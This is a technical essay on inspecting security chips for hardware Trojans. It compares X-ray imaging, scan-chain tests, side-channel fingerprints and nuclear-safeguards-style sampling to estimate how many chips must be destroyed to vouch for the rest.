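### How long a whole chip would take

Aidukas and colleagues recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second, an element being the smallest volume that the scan can tell apart from its neighbours. In 40 hours that makes 2 billion elements of 4 × 4 × 4 nanometres, or about 130 cubic micrometres. A security chip is vastly larger. For just one square millimetre of circuitry, 10 micrometres deep, the calculation is

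1 mm² × 10 µm = 10¹⁶ nm³

10¹⁶ ÷ 4³ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ elements

1.6 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 14,000 per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 350 years.

Few inspections need 4 nanometres, though. If the elements are five times larger in each direction, the same volume contains 125 times fewer of them. Brighter X-rays help as well. *SLS-2*, a description of the upgrade to the Swiss Light Source, expects about 40 times as many coherent high-energy X-rays. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports accordingly that the 40-hour scan could in theory take one hour. For the square millimetre above, the times would be as follows:

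| Resolution | At the 2024 rate | With 40 times the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 350 years | 9 years |
| 20 nm | 2.8 years | 26 days |
| 50 nm | 66 days | 40 hours |
| 100 nm | 8 days | 5 hours |

These figures assume that the instrument records elements at the same rate whatever their size. Coarse scans may be even faster, because larger elements are easier to distinguish. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) state in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* that the number of photons required for a given volume falls with the fourth power of the element's size. Going from 4 to 50 nanometres therefore cuts the number of elements by a factor of about 2,000 and the number of photons by a factor of about 24,000. At some point, however, the motors that move the chip limit the scan speed.

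In 2020, Holler and colleagues similarly predicted that better X-ray sources and optics would provide 10,000 times as much usable light, enough to inspect a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. In 2025, the Swiss team of Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues still considered X-ray methods too slow for large-scale chip inspection (*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

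Other synchrotrons have concentrated on speed. At Britain's Diamond Light Source, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in less than three hours (*High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, 2022). At that rate, scanning the 1,250 such cubes in the square millimetre would take about five months. Huang quotes three hours for "20 cubic microns", probably from this result, but the cube's volume is 8,000 cubic micrometres, so the method is about 400 times faster than his figure implies.

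Imaging a chip also takes a lot of computing. In *BeST*, Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues (2026) scanned part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller at the German synchrotron laboratory DESY, after thinning it from the back. Small errors in the recorded beam positions made the usual reconstruction unusable. Their new method, which fits all the views to a single three-dimensional model from the start, recovered the wiring with edges sharp to about 23 nanometres. The reconstruction took 35 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a region about 42 micrometres square. A square millimetre is about 560 times that area and would take nearly 20,000 processor-hours. That is within the budget of a state or a large company, but not of a hobbyist.

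Several groups want to shorten scans by using what they already know about chips. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* exploits the regular geometry that design rules impose, and Holler and colleagues suggest using the design files as well. Using the design files makes sense for finding manufacturing faults, but it is risky when looking for sabotage, because a program given the published layout may fill in a poorly measured spot with what the layout shows there, erasing the change the inspector is looking for. It is safer to rely only on assumptions that apply to chip wiring in general.

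The prospects are quite good for a small chip made in an old process. The narrowest wires in a 130-nanometre process are about 160 nanometres wide, so a resolution of 50 nanometres would be ample. According to the table above, scanning four square millimetres at that resolution would take about a week at an upgraded synchrotron. If the chip also survived the thinning and the radiation, a match would show that the cells and wiring of that particular chip follow the layout, apart from changes too small to resolve. The owner would still have to accompany the chip to the synchrotron and back, or trust the courier. So far, though, each match from the scans described here has covered at most a few thousandths of a square millimetre.

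### Scanners that fit in a laboratory

Synchrotrons are scarce, and a government may not want to send a sensitive chip to a shared research facility. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) programme to make imaging advanced chips much faster. The US standards institute NIST has been developing an X-ray scanner that fits in an ordinary laboratory. One of its purposes is to check that circuits from outside suppliers contain no unwanted structures, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), which describes a detector for the scanner.

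The scanner is a converted electron microscope. Its beam strikes a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays in a spot about 100 nanometres wide. The X-rays spread out as they pass through the circuit and cast an enlarged shadow on a detector. Because the circuit is only about 10 micrometres from the spot and the detector is 256 millimetres away, the shadow is about 25,000 times larger than the circuit.

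Levine and colleagues used this scanner to image 100 square micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip and compared the result with the layout, structure by structure. They knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. The circuit matched, but the most prominent features in the image were squares of the foundry's fill metal, which were not in the layout file. A comparison program has to ignore these squares without also ignoring real additions to the circuit. The reconstruction also merged some neighbouring vias, which the program could mistake for a short circuit.

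Collecting those data took 20 days with a detector that had about 240 pixels and worked only near absolute zero. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, replaced it with a commercial detector that has more than four million pixels. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of the same circuit in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, which was enough to show the 160-nanometre wires clearly. Less than two hours of data would have given much the same image. Commercial laboratory scanners typically reach a resolution of only 300 nanometres to a micrometre.

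This is rapid progress, but the scanned area measures only about 25 by 10 micrometres. A square millimetre contains 4,000 such areas, and scanning them all at two hours each would take 11 months. Fonseca and colleagues expect synchrotrons to remain faster and sharper. They aim to help factories find faults in small regions within a day, which the new scanner can already do for chips made with older processes.

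The scanner can't check a chip that someone intends to use, because preparing the chip ruins it. Before scanning, the researchers removed everything above the lowest six circuit layers, thinned the silicon underneath to 8.6 micrometres and coated it with platinum. As with delayering, a match is therefore evidence about a sacrificed sample. But the scan itself doesn't destroy the sample, so a second laboratory can examine the same circuit with its own equipment.

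## What can electrical tests add?

Infrared imaging leaves most of a working chip's wiring unchecked, and X-rays are still too slow to cover it. Electrical tests are fast and leave the chip intact, so they can be run on every chip in a delivery. But they only measure how a chip behaves, and an altered chip may behave correctly throughout the test.

### Testing through the scan chain

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip's ordinary pins and compares the outputs with those predicted by a simulation of the design. This works poorly for logic deep inside the chip, because the tester may need thousands of steps to bring the registers into a state where a fault would show. Scan chains solve this problem by connecting the registers end to end in test mode, so the tester can load any combination of values, one bit at a time.

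Suppose four registers hold A, B, C and D, and a fifth stores F. The tester shifts in 1, 1, 0 and 0, runs the chip normally for one clock cycle, and shifts the contents out. A and B were both 1, so the fifth register should now hold 0.

Factories use scan chains to find manufacturing defects, most of which they model as stuck-at faults, where a wire always carries 0 or always carries 1. To reveal such a fault, a pattern has to put the opposite value on the wire and let the difference reach a register. For F, four of the 16 possible patterns together reveal every stuck-at fault: 1100, 0011, 0101 and 1010, written in the order ABCD. These are also the four inputs for which swapping B and C gives a wrong answer, so this test would catch the swap. Tiny Tapeout's *Tiny SCAN chain tester* is a small circuit for practising the procedure. It has two four-bit registers, one of which has faults that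 the user can switch on.

Factories measure coverage as the share of possible faults in the netlist that their test patterns reveal. An added gate isn't in the netlist, so a test with 100% coverage can miss it. Suppose the Trojan from the first section, which forces F to 0, activates only when a 32-bit register holds one particular number. If each of the four patterns puts a random number in that register, the chance that any of them triggers the Trojan is about one in a billion.

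Testing for longer soon stops helping. With 10,000 registers in one chain and 10 million bits shifted per second, each pattern takes a millisecond to shift in. At that rate, hitting a 32-bit trigger by chance would take about 50 days on average, and hitting a 64-bit trigger would take almost 600 million years.

Scan tests can detect some changes that a microscope misses. An XNOR cell may look just like the XOR cell it replaces, but its output is wrong for every input, so any test pattern that carries this output to a register exposes the swap.

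### Comparing a chip with its source code

Manufacturers usually keep their factory test patterns secret. Azriel and Mendelson propose in *Towards Open Scan for the Open-source Hardware* that makers of open chips publish these patterns, along with instructions for entering test mode and a list matching each register in the chain to one in the source. A user or certification laboratory could then compare the chip with its source in stages.

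The inspector first checks that the chain contains the right number of registers, then works out which registers affect which others. For each pair, the inspector flips one register and sees whether the other's next value changes. The fraction of random inputs for which it changes is called the first register's influence on the second. For example, flipping A changes F only if B is 1 and C and D are not both 1, so A's influence on F is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. An influence this large shows up after a few random inputs, but finding an influence of one in 30,000 takes tens of thousands of them. The bits of a 32-bit trigger have far less influence than that.

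The next stage looks for registers that someone has left out of the chain. The inspector loads a pattern, lets the chip run for several clock ticks and records the state after each. The inspector then feeds these states into a simulation of the source, one tick at a time. If the chip and the simulation move from the same visible state to different next states, something outside the chain must have affected the chip. Finally, the inspector applies the factory patterns and others generated from the source.

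Azriel and Mendelson tried this only in simulation. They added or removed random gates in four open designs of roughly 6,000 to 180,000 cells, and at least one stage detected a deviation every time. The factory-style patterns missed some changes, all of which only added gates.

They also tried a public collection of Trojans. One that went undetected was an addition to an encryption circuit, with very low influence. Another group altered only the timing of signals, which the simulation did not model but a test at full speed would probably reveal. Most of the Trojans in the AES encryption circuits were detected at the first stage because their registers had joined the scan chain and made it longer, which a competent attacker would avoid.

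### When the chip can detect the test

A signal inside the chip puts the registers into test mode, and a Trojan can use the same signal to disable its trigger during testing, which takes only one extra gate. None of the Trojans in Azriel and Mendelson's collection had such a gate, but the two researchers believe that some could have escaped the scan completely with one. They call this arguably the most serious limitation of their method.

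The test is circular, as bunniestudios points out, because its results come from the suspect circuit itself. Even trying every possible pattern would not help if the chip behaves differently during the test.

Huang's answer is to combine the test with an infrared image:

1. An altered chip that passes the test must contain the honest behaviour for the test, the altered behaviour for normal use, and something that switches between them.
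2. This takes more logic than the published design contains.
3. An infrared image limits how much extra logic the chip can have.
4. If deceiving the test takes more logic than the image could miss, a chip that passes both checks has not been altered in this way.

The weakened encryption circuit from the previous section shows why neither imaging nor scan testing is enough alone. It has altered connections but no added cells, so it looks right in the image. A scan test would find registers loading the wrong values. To hide this from the scan test, the attacker would have to add cells that restore the original connections in test mode, and those cells might show up in the image.

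An attacker may need only a few extra cells to fool the test. To hide the swap of B and C, they could add two multiplexers, cells that pass on one of two inputs, and use them to swap the wires back during the test. Huang thinks a simple scan test may suffice at 130 nanometres, where infrared can resolve single gates. At 22 nanometres, where infrared might miss a couple of dozen flip-flops, the test has to be harder to fool. He suggests dividing the scan chain into segments and feeding each one data that can't be predicted from the others. Running the test at high speed also helps, since the extra logic then has to sit close to the circuit it imitates.

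Huang's 2023 paper describes another method, which mixes values from normal operation and the self-test into one checksum. An altered chip would then need an extra flip-flop and a handful of gates for every bit to track what an unaltered chip would have stored. Designers could include more bits until the circuitry needed to hide an alteration was large enough to see. Azriel and Mendelson likewise propose a small circuit that computes a hash of the registers during normal operation, so that an inspector can compare the two modes without reading out secrets.

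Huang roughly estimated that a few bits would be enough at 28 nanometres. That looks optimistic compared with his later figure of a couple of dozen flip-flops for an unpolished 22-nanometre chip.

### Objections and progress

An attacker can build the deception from spare gates without adding a cell. When a reader raised this objection, Huang replied that designers can connect the spare gates to the scan chain, so that removing one changes the test results. In the discussion under *Huang* (2024) on LWN, a Linux news site, another reader objected that the manufacturer sets up the scan chain. That objection is fair if the scan test is used alone. The combined argument still holds if the scan chain is rigged, provided the rigging takes up visible space.

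An attacker might also rebuild part of the legitimate logic with fewer gates and use the space saved for the deception, so that the total gate count still matches the design. An open layout helps the inspector detect this by allowing a comparison of each cell's position and type as well as the total, though infrared identifies cell types only roughly.

The second step of the argument is the weakest, because nobody has proved how much logic a chip would need to deceive a test. In 2024, Huang hoped that formal methods could establish a limit for a given test, and said that the technique remains probabilistic without such a proof. He had already demonstrated the imaging half, except for the automatic gate count. In a December 2024 talk, he listed the combined check among the next steps.

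The clearest progress since then came in May 2026, when bunniestudios put an upper limit of a few dozen bytes on the hidden memory the Baochip-1x could contain. This makes a meaningful electrical test possible. A user can fill all the published memory with unpredictable data and ask for it back, and a chip with almost no other memory can't return that data correctly while also storing a large malicious program. There is no comparable result for hidden logic, and the combined check still needs a blind trial on manufactured chips with planted changes.

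Two related proposals combine self-tests with electron microscopy instead of infrared. *Golden Gates* (Shi, Vashistha and colleagues, 2019) adds small circuits to the design. Their cells serve as authentic examples for judging every other cell in the images. A built-in exhaustive test addresses attacks on those circuits and changes to the wiring. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Using Combined Self-Testing and Imaging* (Vashistha, Lu and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea and evaluates it on a 90-nanometre chip and a 28-nanometre FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure.

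An electrical test can show that at least the example cells work as they should. This fills a gap in the blind test of four chips, which could not have exposed a foundry that altered every copy of a cell in the same way.

### Fingerprints from power, radio emissions and delay

Inspectors may also be able to detect extra circuitry by its physical effects. Even when the chip's outputs are all correct, the circuitry draws current, emits a weak electromagnetic field and slows signals on the wires it is attached to. Inspectors can record these effects while the chip performs a fixed task and use the record as a fingerprint.

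Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed measuring a few chips from a batch, then opening only those to confirm that they are authentic. Inspectors build a statistical fingerprint from the measurements and compare the remaining chips with it, without damaging them. In power simulations, Agrawal et al. detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

Results on real chips are less impressive because small variations in doping, layer thickness and wire width make even unaltered chips draw different amounts of power. Suppose the power draw of unaltered chips has a standard deviation of 3%, and a Trojan adds 0.1%. A threshold that flags 1% of unaltered chips would flag about 1.1% of altered ones, so the test would be nearly useless. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips. Practical methods therefore measure how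 the signal changes over time, or compare one part of a chip with another, because neighbouring parts tend to vary together.

*Method Taking into Account Process Dispersions to Detect Hardware Trojan Horse* (Ngo, Najm and colleagues, 2014) reports a detection probability above 99% for Trojans larger than 1% of the original circuit. The journal version, *Method taking into account process dispersion to detect hardware Trojan Horse*, warns that results on real silicon depend strongly on manufacturing variation and on the Trojan's exact size and location. *Implementation-Based Design Fingerprinting for Robust IC Fraud Detection* (Shey, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) also accounts for ageing, which adds further variation, and reports nearly 100% accuracy on new chips only when at least 2.5% of the gates had changed.

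In an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates, 1% is 150 gates and 2.5% is 375. On a chip with more than a million cells, 1% is over 10,000. The digital version of the A2 Trojan requires only 91 cells, and the Ibex backdoor replaces two or three, so fingerprints are a poor way to look for a small, well-designed Trojan. They are probably much better at detecting a substitute chip with a different layout, because nearly all its wires would have different lengths and delays.

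Delay has an advantage over power as a fingerprint because a gate attached to a wire slows that wire even while the Trojan is dormant, so the tester doesn't have to find the trigger. To measure delay, the tester loads values through the scan chain and shortens the time between two clock ticks until a register stores the wrong result. Each measurement covers one path, so the rest of the chip doesn't mask the slowdown. But path delays also vary between Trojan-free chips, and that variation can mask the effect of a small extra load.

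### Recent experiments

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) proposes power measurements as a middle tier between functional tests and laboratory forensics. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,000 power recordings of an unmodified microcontroller encrypting data, then used it to score recordings of altered versions. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% to 5% of genuine devices fail.

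The alterations were made in software. One stood in for a hardware Trojan by running an extra loop when the first byte of the input had a particular value. A random input has a 1 in 256 chance of triggering it, so 2,000 random inputs would trigger it about eight times. A real attacker would choose a much rarer trigger. The researchers also included a hidden command that the encryption task never called, as an example of what this kind of screening can't detect. The set-up used only one target board, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the problem, which is telling a small change from the normal differences between chips.

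Other researchers are trying to do without a reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) sorts a chip's electromagnetic emissions into groups and tests statistically whether two groups explain them better than one. A second group suggests that something has switched on. The method clearly separated normal from Trojan-activated operation in AES-128 encryption circuits with four different Trojans. But the Trojan must activate during the measurement, so the problem of guessing the trigger remains. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) deal with Trojans that are always active, which need no trigger but also have no dormant state for comparison.

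### Where golden chips come from

Most fingerprinting needs golden chips, but there may be none, since the foundry could have altered every chip, as Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor point out in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection*. Agrawal and colleagues' approach gets around this by destroying the reference chips to check them. Inspectors have to record each chip's fingerprint before they delayer it. If the images then match the golden layout, the fingerprint came from a good chip and can serve as a reference. Anything the images miss also becomes part of the reference, so neither the imaging nor the fingerprint comparison would reveal a look-alike cell present in every chip.

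An open layout can provide a reference without destroying chips. The layout gives the length of every wire and the type of every cell, and the PDK describes how fast the transistors switch and how much current they draw. Anyone can use this information to simulate the delays and power use of an unmodified chip. But the suspected foundry supplies the transistor models, and real batches deviate from them. Simulation can probably predict the relative delays of many paths better than the exact delay of one. Li and colleagues propose replacing the golden chip with on-chip sensors, though the foundry makes those sensors too.

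### Test access on a chip that holds keys

A scan chain lets users inspect every register, but it also lets a thief read the keys. Makers of security chips therefore often disable it permanently after the factory test, so users can't inspect the chip either. Huang suggests letting users run the test first and then cut off access with a fuse on the chip. Azriel and Mendelson similarly propose verifying the chip in a separate phase before it receives its secrets. If access has to stay open longer, the chip can erase its registers whenever it enters or leaves test mode.

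The fuse is the safer choice for a chip that an attacker may obtain, but nobody can repeat the scan test once the fuse is blown. A later owner has to trust the first owner's result or rely on infrared imaging, which still works. The fuse circuit also needs checking, because an altered one could appear to close the scan chain while leaving hidden access to it.

A scan test needs only modest equipment. The engineer hyabc, who describes testing a new chip in *Silicon Bring-Up*, used a custom circuit board, a power supply, an oscilloscope and an FPGA board that generated the patterns and read the chip's responses. At a millisecond per pattern, 10,000 patterns take 10 seconds per chip. The main work is designing the board and preparing the patterns, which users can share. Azriel and Mendelson suggest that the maker supply the board, or at least publish its design.

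Fingerprinting also requires little work until a chip fails and needs forensic examination. If inspectors screen 10,000 chips that match the design, a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 100 of them. Thummala and colleagues put forensic examination at days to weeks per device. At a week each, one laboratory examining chips one at a time would need about two years to clear all 100. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would need almost ten years. Any chip the laboratory delayers is also destroyed.

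## How many chips must be destroyed to vouch for the rest?

Close inspection destroys a chip, so inspectors can open only some of the chips in a delivery and must judge the rest from that sample. The number they have to open depends mainly on the smallest number of altered chips they want to be able to detect.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a delivery has N chips, someone has altered D of them, and inspectors pick n at random to destroy. Let C(N, n) be the number of different samples of n chips that they could draw. C(N − D, n) of those samples contain no altered chip, so the probability of missing them all is

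C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n).

With ten chips, two of them altered, and a sample of three, that is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%.

In practice, inspectors choose the chance of missing that they can accept, called β, and want to know the smallest n that achieves it. It helps to rewrite the probability as a product with one factor for each altered chip:

(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1)).

The first factor is the chance that one particular altered chip stays out of the sample. The next is the chance that another one does too, given that the first did, and so on. The denominators run from N down to N − D + 1. If each is replaced by their average, N − (D − 1)/2, all D factors become equal, and setting the product to β gives

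n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2),

rounded up to a whole chip.

For 1,000 chips, 50 of them altered, and β = 5%, the first bracket is 0.0582 and the second 975.5, so n is 57. The table repeats the calculation for other values of D. The times assume 36 hours per chip on one microscope, which is how long the 28-nanometre chip took in the blind test.

| Altered chips among 1,000 | Chips to destroy | Microscope time |
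|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 44 days |
| 50 | 57 | 86 days |
| 30 | 94 | 141 days |
| 10 | 258 | 387 days |
| 1 | 950 | 3.9 years |

Ten microscopes would cut the 86 days to about nine, but they wouldn't save any chips.

*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, derives the same formula for checking election counts and shows that it is an upper bound, so auditors who use it never sample too few. Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) gives a simpler estimate for β = 5%, N × (1 − e^(−3/D)). For 1,000 chips, it gives a sample of 59 if 50 are altered and 260 if 10 are.

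If inspectors open 57 chips and find no alterations, the delivery could still contain up to 49 altered chips without contradicting the 95% claim. A sample of that size has only a 45% chance of catching at least one altered chip if the delivery contains ten, and a 6% chance if it contains one.

If the share of altered chips stays the same, the number that must be destroyed grows much more slowly than the delivery. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* tabulates sample sizes for Los Alamos National Laboratory. To have 95% confidence of finding an altered item when 5% are altered, inspectors need to check 45 items out of 100, 57 out of 1,000 and 59 out of 10,000. The number is still 59 for ten million. With fewer than 20 items, they have to check every one. Small buyers therefore lose a much larger share of their chips, and would benefit from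 ordering together and sharing one sample.

But if the number of altered chips stays the same while the delivery grows, the sample has to grow too. Catching at least one of ten altered chips among ten million means destroying about 2.6 million.

### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used this arithmetic for decades. Its safeguards manual (IAEA, 1982) gives the formula above and a simpler version, N × (1 − β^(1/D)), which calls for slightly more samples than necessary. For the 1,000 chips, the simpler version gives 59 and 259, while the exact answers are 57 and 258. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, find that an exact calculation saves the agency at most three samples, which is a worthwhile saving for chips that take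 36 hours each.

Nuclear inspectors have a good way to choose D. They divide the amount of material a country would need to divert by the amount in each container. In one of the manual's examples, a plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so D is 75 and the sample is 470 containers.

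Security chips have no such natural minimum. An attacker may need only one altered chip in the machine that signs a company's software updates, so D is 1 and sampling is nearly useless. If the chips instead measure what thousands of AI processors are doing, a cheat who alters ten of them probably gains little, and inspectors can reasonably choose a larger D. They should choose D before opening any chips, because it affects the cost more than anything else in the formula.

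### When inspectors can overlook an altered chip

The calculation so far assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. On the 28-nanometre chip in the blind test, they found only three of six replaced cells. They might therefore miss a Trojan made of a single replaced cell about half the time, even in a chip they examine.

If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability q, opening n chips is worth roughly as much as opening q × n chips with a perfect method. They have to divide the sample size by q, and the exact answer is slightly higher still in some cases. For 1,000 chips and β = 5%, the numbers become:

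| Altered chips among 1,000 | No altered chip overlooked | 10% overlooked | 50% overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57 | 64 | 115 |
| 10 | 258 | 287 | 517 |
| 1 | 950 | impossible | impossible |

At 36 hours per chip, 115 chips take 173 days and 517 take more than two years. The bottom row is impossible to achieve because inspectors who destroyed all 1,000 chips would still overlook a single altered one 10% or 50% of the time.

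These figures also assume that each miss is independent of the others. That is reasonable if dust on one chip causes the miss, but not for the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified, because inspectors who rely on vias will overlook them on every chip. A larger sample doesn't help with such a change, but a scan test on each sampled chip before it goes to the laboratory may expose it.

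### Changes in a mask and changes in single chips

A change to a mask normally appears in every chip, so D equals N and a sample of one is enough if the inspection is thorough. Destructive inspection works best in this case, because a buyer can spend months photographing the cells, wiring and memories of one chip and apply the result to thousands of others.

Opening a few more chips is still worthwhile. If inspectors independently overlook the change half the time, five chips reduce the chance of missing it to about 3%. A second chip also helps with false alarms, since a change in a mask shows up at the same place on both chips, whereas a speck of dust doesn't. The inspectors in the blind test wrongly flagged 360 of about 1.47 million cells on the 28-nanometre chip. If such alarms fell at random, two chips would share an average of

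360 × 360 ÷ 1,467,851 ≈ 0.09 flagged cells.

Reviewers should have far fewer alarms to check if they look only at those that repeat across chips, though some false alarms will also repeat because certain cells are hard to tell apart on any chip. This shortcut would miss a change made to a single chip, because the change, like dust, wouldn't appear in the same place on other chips.

A foundry that expects inspections can alter only some of the chips. A mask often carries many copies of a small chip, and the foundry prints the whole group repeatedly across the wafer. If the mask has 100 copies and the foundry alters one, a delivery of 1,000 chips contains about ten altered ones, and a random sample needs 258 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors who know where each die sat on the mask can take one from each of the 100 positions and be sure to include an altered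 one. To know the positions, they have to pick the dies from an unsawn wafer or trust what the foundry tells them.

The foundry could also print a few wafers from a second, altered set of masks. If it does this for one wafer in a lot of 25, then 4% of the chips carry the change, and inspectors must randomly sample 71 of 1,000 chips to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If they can tell which wafer each chip came from, they need only 25 chips, one from each wafer.

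Changes to individual chips are much harder to catch by sampling. A courier can swap one finished chip for another, and a well-equipped laboratory can cut and reconnect wires on a single die with an ion beam. Such attacks may be very rare and aimed at one person. If one chip in a batch of 1,000 is altered, a buyer picked at random has a 0.1% chance of receiving it, but the intended victim may be certain to get it. Inspectors would have to destroy 950 chips for a 95% chance of finding it, leaving only 50 to use. An owner worried about such an attack needs evidence about the particular chip, such as infrared images or a scan test, and secure delivery.

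### Mixing cheap and expensive checks

Inspectors might be able to destroy fewer chips by checking many quickly and only a few thoroughly. Nuclear inspectors do this, and Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, calculate how well it works against someone who knows the sampling plan.

In one of their examples, a pond holds 2,500 bundles of spent fuel, each with 96 pins and about two kilograms of plutonium. A thief who wants eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA considers significant, can take one pin from each of 384 bundles, all the pins from four, or something in between. An experienced inspector can use any of these instruments:

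| Instrument | Time per bundle | Smallest theft it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | 3 seconds | all the pins |
| Digital light viewer | 1 minute | 30% of the pins |
| Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes | one pin |

If inspectors check ten bundles with the simple viewer, 65 with the digital viewer and 25 with the scanner, they have a better than 98% chance of catching a thief who takes one pin from each of 384 bundles. If the thief instead takes 28 pins from each of 14 bundles, just too few for the digital viewer to detect, the chance falls to 13%. A plan with a 90% chance of catching the thief, whatever the strategy, requires 172 checks with the simple viewer, 543 with the digital viewer and 379 with the scanner, and takes 53 hours of measuring.

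An attacker who knows that inspectors screen chips with infrared light would likewise make changes slightly too small for infrared to reveal, and the electron microscope would have to catch those. Chip inspectors are in a worse position than nuclear inspectors, because a thief who takes one fuel pin at a time has to rob hundreds of bundles to get enough material, whereas a chip attacker can succeed with a tiny change to a single chip. Cheap screening reduces the number of chips that must be destroyed to rule out a crude substitute with a different layout, but not the number needed to find a small, rare change.

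### Mixed lots and later production runs

A delivery may combine chips from several lots, factories or mask sets. The IAEA handles a similar problem by dividing a plant's nuclear material into groups, called strata, and sampling each separately. If inspectors sample the same fraction of every group, a cheat gains nothing by spreading altered items across the groups or concentrating them in one.

For 1,000 chips from four lots of 250, with D = 50 and β = 5%, the fraction is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. That means 15 chips from each lot, or 60 in all, three more than from a single lot because of rounding. If all 50 altered chips are in one lot, the chance of missing them is at most

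(1 − 15/250)^50 ≈ 4.5%.

If they are spread over all four lots, the test of each lot is weaker, but multiplying the four chances of missing gives about the same overall chance.

The plan gives 95% confidence of detecting tampering only if at least 50 chips in the whole delivery are altered. A buyer who will send one lot to an embassy and the rest to schools may want the same confidence of detecting a smaller number of altered chips in the embassy's lot, which requires a larger sample from that lot.

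Inspectors looking for altered masks need at least one chip from every mask set, but they can't rely on the manufacturer to tell them how many sets it used. Factories mark mask revisions on the die, and a dishonest factory would copy the original design's marking onto the altered mask. Unless the inspectors watched production, they have to treat the delivery as a mixture of unknown proportions and take a random sample large enough that it is likely to include a chip from the smallest share they care about.

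Each new production run needs its own sample, even if earlier samples were clean. The foundry may replace a mask, move production to another factory or adjust its process between runs, and an attacker can use any of these changes as an opportunity to tamper with the chip. Later inspections should be cheaper, because the laboratory already knows how to prepare the chip and can compare the new images with the old ones as well as with the layout.

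### Drawing the sample

The formula assumes that nobody can predict which chips the inspectors will choose. If the manufacturer knows which 57 chips they will open, it can alter the other 943 with no chance of being caught. It gains a similar advantage if the inspectors always take the top tray, every twentieth serial number, or a box labelled "for testing".

The manufacturer should therefore hand over the complete delivery, with a list of serial numbers, before the inspectors draw random numbers to choose the sample. If they draw the numbers first, the list of chosen chips can leak while there is still time to act on it.

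Wendelberger describes a working example of this at Los Alamos. When an inventory begins, the laboratory locks the affected areas in its accounting software so that nobody can enter transactions. A program then randomly selects items to measure and lists their locations. Items with an intact tamper-indicating seal are exempt from selection, because the seal shows that nobody has opened them since an earlier measurement.

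The inspectors would seal the whole delivery of chips, draw the sample and keep custody of the chosen chips until they reach the laboratory. The rest should stay sealed until the results arrive. With a single microscope, a sample of 57 would take nearly three months. A buyer in a hurry could install the chips earlier and replace them if the inspectors find an alteration, but an altered chip might have leaked its keys by then.

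A sample drawn later covers more of the supply chain. Dies taken from a wafer at the foundry give good evidence about the masks but none about the packaging firm. Packaged chips taken from the buyer's warehouse give evidence about both, and about the delivery, but an altered chip found there is harder to blame on anyone in particular. Buyers who want to know where a change came from can take a few chips at each stage.

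Someone who would be harmed by a biased sample should draw it. If the manufacturer selects the chips, even a respected laboratory can show only that those chips are good. When the buyer and the manufacturer distrust each other, they can choose the chips by throwing dice together or by agreeing to use a future public lottery result, so that neither controls the selection. The inspectors should also draw a few spare chips, in case an operator ruins one while removing its layers or a second laboratory wants to repeat the work.

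### What the industrial standards assume

Manufacturers have long sampled deliveries for defects, but the existing standards may not be enough here, because engineers designed them for accidental defects, whereas an adversary chooses where to put each change.

The objection doesn't apply to the sampling formula itself, which holds however the attacker chose the D chips to alter, because the inspectors pick their sample at random. The IAEA tested this with game theory. It let a cheat divide the theft among different groups of containers in the way hardest to detect, then found the inspectors' best response. In its worked example, the sample sizes for the two largest groups rose only from 470 to 479 and from 475 to 477.

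The rules surrounding the formula work much less well against an attacker than the formula itself. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the latest edition of ISO 2859-1, is for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. It allows smaller samples after consistently good quality, and now also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots. This makes sense for a factory whose machines drift slowly out of adjustment, but an attacker can deliver unaltered lots until the inspections relax, then deliver the altered one.

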